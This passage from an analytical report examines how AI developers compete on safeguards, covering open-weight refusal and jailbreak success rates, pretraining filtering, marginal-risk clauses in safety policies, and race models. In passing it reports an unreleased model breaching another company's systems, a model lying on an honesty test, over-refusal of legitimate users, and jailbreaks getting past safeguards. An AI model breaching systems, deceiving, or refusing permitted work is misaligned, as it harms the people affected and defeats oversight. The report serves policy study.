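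Venice competes on permissiveness much more openly than OpenAI or Google does. It could enter the market cheaply because Mistral had already paid to train the model. Published weights therefore allow a company with no leading model of its own to offer some of the loosest safeguards available. A large developer that matched Venice's refusal rate would risk its other business, as OpenAI's investors seem to have feared over the adult mode.

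The catalogue also makes switching very easy. A customer whose request Claude declines can send it to an uncensored model through the same service, then return to Claude for the next task. If many people work this way, a strict supplier loses single requests but keeps the customer, a much smaller loss than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Other people have published 73 repackaged copies of the model Venice commissioned, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or Venice's service. At least one of those projects imitates a chatbot made for criminals.

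### Whether developers of open-weight models compete on weak safeguards

Venice advertises how rarely its models refuse. The developers of the strongest open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, might also be competing on low refusal rates, but less openly, or they might spend little on safeguards. Government testers have produced much of the evidence.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The publisher was not neutral, since the announcement also quotes the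 US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", but the 86-point gap is too large to be explained by presentation.

One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights. If all four count equally towards the 8%, gpt-oss answered at most about a third of the requests. A developer can therefore train an open-weight model to refuse fairly reliably, at least until somebody edits its weights.

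DeepSeek's later V4 Pro looks stricter on the surface. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that it refused every direct test request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. But attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and a jailbreak published for the previous model still worked unchanged. This looks much more like neglect than a sales strategy. A company seeking a reputation for permissiveness would hardly train its model to refuse every direct request, and one that took misuse very seriously would have fixed a publicly known weakness.

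Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, has a more mixed record. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the company's June model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on known software flaws and stated no malicious purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

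CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloaded it would probably run it, but tested the American models with their filters on. The comparison fairly reflects what users get. It can't show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than its American rivals', because some of the American refusals presumably came from filters.

GLM-5.2 readily builds attacks, which is the best evidence that its permissiveness is deliberate. Security engineers do this work lawfully, and Anthropic offers its less restricted models only to customers it has vetted, so a model that does the work for anyone has an obvious appeal. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, behaved the same way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. Both companies may also have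 lacked a good way to tell engineers from criminals, which is hard for anyone who publishes weights.

Z.ai's next release is hard to reconcile with deliberate competition to loosen safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

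Those precautions did not hold up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and this may have influenced their description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". Still, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Z.ai's screening and monitoring.

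The developers seem to compete on capability and price, and to give safeguards little attention. CAISI notes that Z.ai published its own results on coding tests but none on safeguards. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and better refusals would be a poor investment for a company of that size if outsiders could remove them within days.

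Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what other published models could do. This is a better test of whether to publish a model than any refusal rate, because it measures how capable a determined user could make the model. But the comparison with other published models becomes easier to pass whenever a rival publishes a stronger one.

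### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals only cover up a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch that differed only in their training text. They removed documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons from some of the training sets.

The researchers' filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a long list. A small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The full two-stage process needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

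To see what the models had learned, the researchers tested them with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the format that was hardest to answer using shortcuts, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted a fine-tuning attack in which the researchers tried to teach them the missing biology. They resisted through all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier methods had lasted. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of the best existing safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing biology. Businesses often fine-tune published models on their own documents, and many probably weaken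 the refusals without meaning to.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the request or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model, though a strong model might explain it to someone who could not otherwise follow it. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, blocked this use of outside information. But every defence the researchers tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

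The experiment's 7-billion-parameter models were also far smaller than leading models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The tests measured knowledge, not whether anyone could use a model to make a weapon. The researchers also tried training models on false information about the same subjects, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

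Hacking is probably the hardest subject to filter. Biologists can do most of their work without the details of dangerous pathogens, but attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing one. Removing that knowledge would make a model much worse at coding, the skill Z.ai advertises. Filtering is therefore least useful against hacking, the area where governments have tested published models most closely.

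Even in biology, filtering takes knowledge away from honest researchers as well as dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the supplier of a hosted model could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model could not control such a database after publishing it.

Lee and colleagues (2025), cited in *Deep Ignorance*, tried a related approach on a smaller scale. They transferred a model's abilities to a new one using filtered data, but tested only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. Several leading developers have also mentioned filtering their pretraining text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the results. Buyers cannot easily tell a carefully filtered model from a carelessly filtered one, so developers get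 little commercial reward for filtering carefully.

### How much a hosted model's refusals still prevent

A hosted model's refusal keeps help from a user only if the user cannot get the same help from a published model. Refusals therefore prevent more when published models lag further behind the best hosted ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, and other government tests found somewhat shorter gaps. The table shows how much earlier a hosted model had reached similar results.

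| Published model | What the testers measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Just under 7 months |

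UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models published between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to be shrinking. The institute warns against assuming this will continue, because two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026.

Test results for Kimi K3 gave some support to that warning in July. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, UK AISI and CAISI found that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could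 probably carry out an attack on a small, poorly defended company if somebody gave it access to the network.

When GLM-5.3 appeared in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with its cybersecurity skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat and cites Kimi K3's failures, but Kimi K3 is a different and slightly older model. Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the kind Mythos Preview first showed in April, which would imply a gap of four to five months. The security firm Irregular was more restrained. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular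 had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

All these gaps are for models as their developers published them. CAISI did not test any version with the trained refusals removed, and nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of the best uncensored model. Removing refusals would probably make little difference to the hacking results, because the testers met few refusals. In biology, where refusals are more common, an uncensored version would arrive a little later than the published model and might be slightly less capable. UK AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its hacking results.

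Somebody with only a laptop is much further behind the frontier than the table suggests. About 41% of the uncensored models and copies in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop. The leading published models are much larger, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Anyone who can rent a server, or pay a company that hosts uncensored models, can get closer to the frontier.

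A strict supplier's refusals therefore achieve more for some tasks than for others. Refusing to write erotica or a scam email prevents very little, because small uncensored models have been able to do both for years. It mostly delays the user by a few minutes and loses the supplier some goodwill. But when only the newest hosted models can build an attack, their refusal could keep it from most criminals for roughly four to eight months.

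Those months help only if defenders use them to find and repair vulnerabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected security teams. According to Fasano and colleagues, the teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became widely available. If a software maker repaired a vulnerability in that time, GLM-5.3's users can no longer exploit it on an updated system.

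## Company policies that let one developer follow another's lower safeguards

AI developers' safety policies set out which dangerous abilities the companies test for and which safeguards those abilities call for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such a policy. Some policies include a marginal-risk clause, which allows lower safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model without them. These clauses reflect the fact that refusals prevent less harm once a comparable model is available elsewhere.

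### When the marginal-risk argument works

The harm a refusal prevents depends on what the refused person does next. Suppose 100 people ask a hosted model for help with an attack, and 90 of them could get equally good help from a rival. Refusing all 100 keeps only ten from getting that help. If the company starts answering, those ten get help too, but the company can also serve the legitimate users its safeguards had been blocking. This reasoning holds for scam emails, which small uncensored models already write well enough.

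A rival's lower safeguards do not justify lowering one's own if the rival's model is weaker. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in a simulated network attack, so an American developer that cited it as a reason to drop its hacking safeguards would be offering an ability that nobody could yet get from a downloadable model.

The rival's model may also be harder to access. Anyone with a browser can use a hosted chatbot, but running a large published model takes a rented server and some skill. If only 30 of the 100 people would do that, refusing stops the other 70. Refusing stops all 100 if the rival has built its model but not released it.

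A developer may justify lowering its safeguards by arguing that a rival's model already offers the same ability. This argument becomes circular when the rival released its model for the same reason. Developer A points to B's model, and B had pointed to C's. Each release adds little to what is already available, but together they may have made a dangerous ability widely available.

Measuring danger against a fixed date avoids this circularity. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as highly capable in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures help with novel chemical and biological weapons against the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change either test. But both companies use the fixed date only to decide whether a model is dangerous, and other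 passages in their policies let rivals' conduct influence how they respond to that danger.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI has the clearest marginal-risk clause. Anthropic's clause mainly concerns whether to go ahead with a risky model, so Anthropic could use it to justify accepting more risk without removing any existing safeguard.

| | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Anthropic (July 2026 version) |
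|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a model with a listed dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals' models |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the argument plays a major role |
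| What the company must publish | The fact that it is adjusting its safeguards, and information showing that they are still stronger than the rival's | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to encourage regulation |
| How far safeguards may fall | To a level still more protective than the rival's, if overall risk does not meaningfully increase | No general limit, but Anthropic pledges to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |
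| Must they rise again when the rival's do? | No | No, but Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's much better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower |

OpenAI wrote that it would stay above the rival's level "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only rivals that release a high-risk system, but the clause also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it. The public cannot misuse an unreleased model, so the argument about misuse would not apply in that case, although the condition on overall risk should prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards.

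A separate passage in OpenAI's framework could matter more than the marginal-risk clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard for OpenAI's next model without anyone invoking that clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but this passage does not require it to announce that a rival's conduct changed the result.

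Anthropic has to explain itself in more detail. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the reports as a way for the company to signal when it considers the industry's overall risk too high. Anthropic can redact the public version of a report but must disclose each redaction.

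The company has pledged to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first generation, whatever its rivals do. Robust here means hard to get around, so the less restrictive biology filter of August 2026 did not necessarily break the pledge, provided it still caught dangerous requests. The policy's list of dangerous abilities does not include hacking, where published models have come closest to the best hosted ones. The company's board can change the policy, including this pledge, after consulting the Trust.

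### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the EU code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, requires an internal body to approve a written safety case before the company can release a model widely, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that the company acknowledges its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. That is a premise of the marginal-risk argument, and a company could later use it to justify weaker security. So far, however, Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for misuse risks and begun tracking some risks earlier, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April update.

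OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it in the same way with existing tools. OpenAI therefore considers what is already available before it sets safeguard requirements, and a harm that fails the test never gets a requirement that a rival's actions could weaken.

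xAI set at least one limit as a plain number. Under its August 2025 framework, it could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Such a limit doesn't depend on what rivals do, so a weaker release elsewhere gives xAI no excuse for missing it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to write and follow a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and California's law on advanced AI, has no marginal-risk clause. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees this for European purposes, and the company must publish material changes to the framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

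The framework borrows one comparison from the code. OpenAI does not have to update its six-monthly report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code's test. This exemption reduces paperwork but does not permit weaker safeguards. So a company that invoked its voluntary clause would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, though OpenAI largely defines "acceptable" itself.

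### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

The best-known recent change to a safety policy is the third version of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It mostly changed the rules for when the company would delay building or releasing a model, and had much less to do with what finished models refuse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

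Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have an equally advanced model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with equally advanced models can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

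Neither promise applies when a developer is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to follow is strongest. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in other circumstances, but did not promise to. Both promises also apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model that was dangerous only because of its skill in hacking or biology would not trigger them.

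Anthropic defends its policy by arguing that a developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If a company is tempted to misjudge its own models because it has made a strict promise, an open exception with a duty to explain may be safer.

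Tegmark blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This doesn't answer Anthropic's point about what one company should do once the race is under way, but it suggests that the industry is partly responsible for its situation.

OpenAI soon showed that a leading company can slow down on its own, at least briefly. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". Two weeks is short, and an embarrassing breach is a stronger motive than a clause in a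 policy, but the pause is evidence against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible.

### How one weak release can move everyone

Suppose developers A, B and C have safeguards at levels 9, 8 and 5 on an invented ten-point scale, where higher is stricter. Each may lower its safeguards to one point above those of its least strict comparable rival. This simplifies OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

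If A's safeguards are at level 9 and B's are at 8, and each company's policy lets it go down to one point above a competitor with a comparable model, neither may lower its safeguards while A and B are the only two developers. Once C releases a comparable model at level 5, both may drop to 6. If C's next model comes out at 2, both may drop to 3. C's releases determine how far A and B may lower their safeguards, even if C has few customers and no interest in what the others do.

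The table shows where the companies end up if each uses its full permission.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before C's release | 9 | 8 | Not yet released |
| C releases at 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C releases at 5; A and B must publish any cut | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C releases at 5; A and B have a fixed floor of 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C later tightens to 8; no restoration rule | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C later tightens to 8; A and B must return to their old levels | 9 | 8 | 8 |

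Requiring developers to publish their reasoning doesn't change the safeguard levels they are permitted, but it can expose a bad comparison. Suppose A wrongly decides that C's weak model is comparable to its own and lowers its safeguards from 9 to 6 without announcing it. B knows that C's model isn't comparable to its own, but A's is, so B may drop to 7 once it finds out. If A has to publish its reasoning, outside testers can point out the mistake, and A may go back to 9 before B moves. The drawback is that B learns immediately that A has loosened its safeguards.

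A fixed floor is simpler because nobody needs to measure C's safeguards to enforce it. A and B keep their safeguards at 7 or above, however low C goes. But they may then keep refusing requests that C's model answers for anyone, which annoys honest users and prevents little harm.

Without a restoration rule, a temporary lapse can become permanent. When C tightens to 8, A and B may stay at 6, and C, whose rivals are now both at 6, may drop back to 7. A rule that requires A and B to return to their old levels fixes this. If the rule only requires them to stay one point above their lowest rival, they recover more slowly, because each is at first the other's lowest rival. They rise to 7, then to 8, and A returns to 9 only in the third round.

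Restoring safeguards also depends on C being able to tighten its own. If C published its weights, copies at level 5 stay in circulation, and A and B can keep citing them to justify weaker safeguards until the model is too outdated to count as comparable.

OpenAI's clause has the relative rule and a publication duty, but no numerical floor or restoration rule. It requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which could stop its safeguards' decline well before 6, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Anthropic has something close to a floor for chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to try to match better safeguards, which could raise its own again, though it need not delay a model to do so.

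### Whether anyone has used these clauses

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a marginal-risk clause. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI may already have grounds to apply its clause to hacking safeguards. In February 2026 it classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, the level at which the clause starts to apply. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about four months behind the best hosted models in hacking, which would place it near the same level. If OpenAI accepted GLM-5.2 as the comparison, it could stay "more protective" with very weak safeguards, because GLM-5.2 builds working attacks without refusing.

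OpenAI strengthened its safeguards instead. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* placed the new model Astra at the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger protections. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework then, but it had told reporters in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could drop the marginal-risk clause, or add the floor and restoration rule that the current version lacks.

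Companies may also have left their clauses unused because they had easier ways to avoid a commitment. Gallagher describes several that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, recorded in 2025 and 2026. In one case, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against GPT-5.3-Codex acting against its developers' intentions, and OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. That reading is strained because the requirement, which covers large-scale use inside the company, has no such condition, although the framework mentions such independence when describing the risk.

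On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further safety checks. A week later, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

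xAI's fixed limit did not last long either. One week after publishing it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the lying test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit.

None of these companies blamed a rival's lower safeguards. Invoking OpenAI's clause would have required a public announcement and a comparison with a named competitor, whereas a company can interpret its own rules narrowly without doing either. Gallagher writes as a critic of the companies, and some of the cases rest on disputed interpretations, but the xAI figures are hard to dismiss.

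In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

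Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public documents. Five companies also answered a survey, but none of the three that failed did, so some of their low marks may reflect missing answers as well as poor practice. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. The finding about pauses is still credible for Anthropic, whose own policy confirms the change. It is much weaker evidence about refusals and filters, since a company can drop a promise to pause and keep every safeguard on the models it already sells.

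Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, because the businesses that use its models can build in whatever controls they need. That is a fair point about a bank or a hospital, but it does not apply to a user who wants no controls. Another developer could cite such a user's copy of a Mistral model when lowering its own safeguards.

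## What existing models of AI races explain

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote policies that allow a rival's carelessness to change what they do. Researchers have built mathematical models of this kind of dependence since at least 2013. Nearly all of these models describe the capability race, in which developers take risks to build faster, and none of the main ones includes a developer's decision about what a finished AI system will refuse. Some of the results still apply to safeguards, but others depend on the race having an end point or on progress being irreversible.

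### Teams that give up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

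A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the change only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It also falls as μ shrinks, because skipping precautions can then make up for a larger difference in skill.

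The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
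| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak takes large risks to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. This result gives only limited support for secrecy, because the teams in this model choose only once and so can't use the information to respond to a rival's conduct.

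Lower enmity makes the race much safer, and there are ways to lower it without making rivals like each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, to causes that the losers value as highly as their own success, enmity effectively halves. With two teams and public capabilities, that would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer every AI company the same terms followed similar logic.

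The score c − s also rests on the assumption that safety slows a developer down. But safeguards on a finished model can speed up its release, as strict biology filters did for Anthropic's Fable 5.

### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single choice with many rounds. In each round, a player chooses Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe players avoid the cost of precautions and move s times as fast. Players share a small benefit in every round, and whoever finishes the race first wins a large prize. A player that always chooses Unsafe has a probability p of a personal setback that wipes out its gains, and one that chooses Unsafe half the time has half that risk. An Unsafe player may also be caught in any round and lose that round's payoff. Over time, players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

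In a short race, the prize is nearly all of the payoff. Two Safe players split it at the end. Two Unsafe players also split it, but they finish s times as fast, so they earn s times as much per round, and they keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Two Safe players do better than two Unsafe players when s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. If Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the setback risk has to exceed one third for both players to be better off playing Safe.

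Players may not choose Safe even when they would all earn more by doing so, because an Unsafe player who meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. If a rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe, an Unsafe player wins three quarters of the prize on average and a Safe player wins one quarter. The setback risk p must therefore offset a threefold advantage as well as the extra speed, so players choose Safe only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in this example. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the players end up Unsafe although they would all earn more by being Safe.

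Below 33%, players earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would then reduce welfare. Over-refusal is similar, in that strictness harms legitimate users more than it protects anyone. But Han and colleagues measure only the players' welfare, which leaves out losses to outsiders, such as a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

A long race is different because the benefits in each round outweigh the distant prize. Unsafe play becomes rare once either the risk of a setback or the chance of being caught is high enough. Players who start Safe and then copy their rival's last move also become more useful. In a short race, a copier does little good because it loses the first round to an Unsafe rival, then moves at the same speed and never catches up. In a long race, it loses very little before it responds. When detection is weak, copiers hold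 out against Unsafe players better than always-Safe players do.

Selling access to finished models looks much more like the long race, because suppliers earn revenue every month and none wins the market permanently by loosening a filter. The personal setback also fits. When the US government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales while its competitors kept selling.

### Developers that have fallen behind

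The effect of falling behind in a race is not obvious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows partly by luck, so the state that is behind may catch up.

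The laggard waits if the states are only moderately hostile or if it is very weak, and catching up then increases the danger. If the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up. By this reasoning, the supplier most likely to loosen its safeguards is a strong competitor that has just lost its lead. OpenAI's "code red" over Gemini 3 is consistent with this, since the company promised a wider range of answers among other improvements, but one episode doesn't establish the pattern.

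Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. A state that had been holding back may decide the improved technology is safe enough to use in its most powerful form. Economists call this risk compensation. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5.1 when it combined more precise cybersecurity filters with looser rules on searching for software vulnerabilities.

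### Racing and pacing while safety advances

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model most directly relevant to whether competitors can restrain themselves. It models the conditions under which two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for developers to slow down.

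At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which covers alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm advances past safety. Once it does, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, and it never falls as the leader gets further ahead of safety.

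On the business side of the model, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance by the same amount.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. They can pace, which means advancing at speed g so that safety keeps up. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. A stream of profits that grows at rate k, when investors discount the future at rate r, is worth 1/(r − k) times its starting level, so pacing is worth

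1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race at full speed, profits grow faster, at α − β, but there is now a hazard λ. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing pays at least as well when the number under its fraction bar is no larger than the one for racing:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β).

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

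λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the extra danger from racing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth. In the full model the hazard can rise during the race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one.

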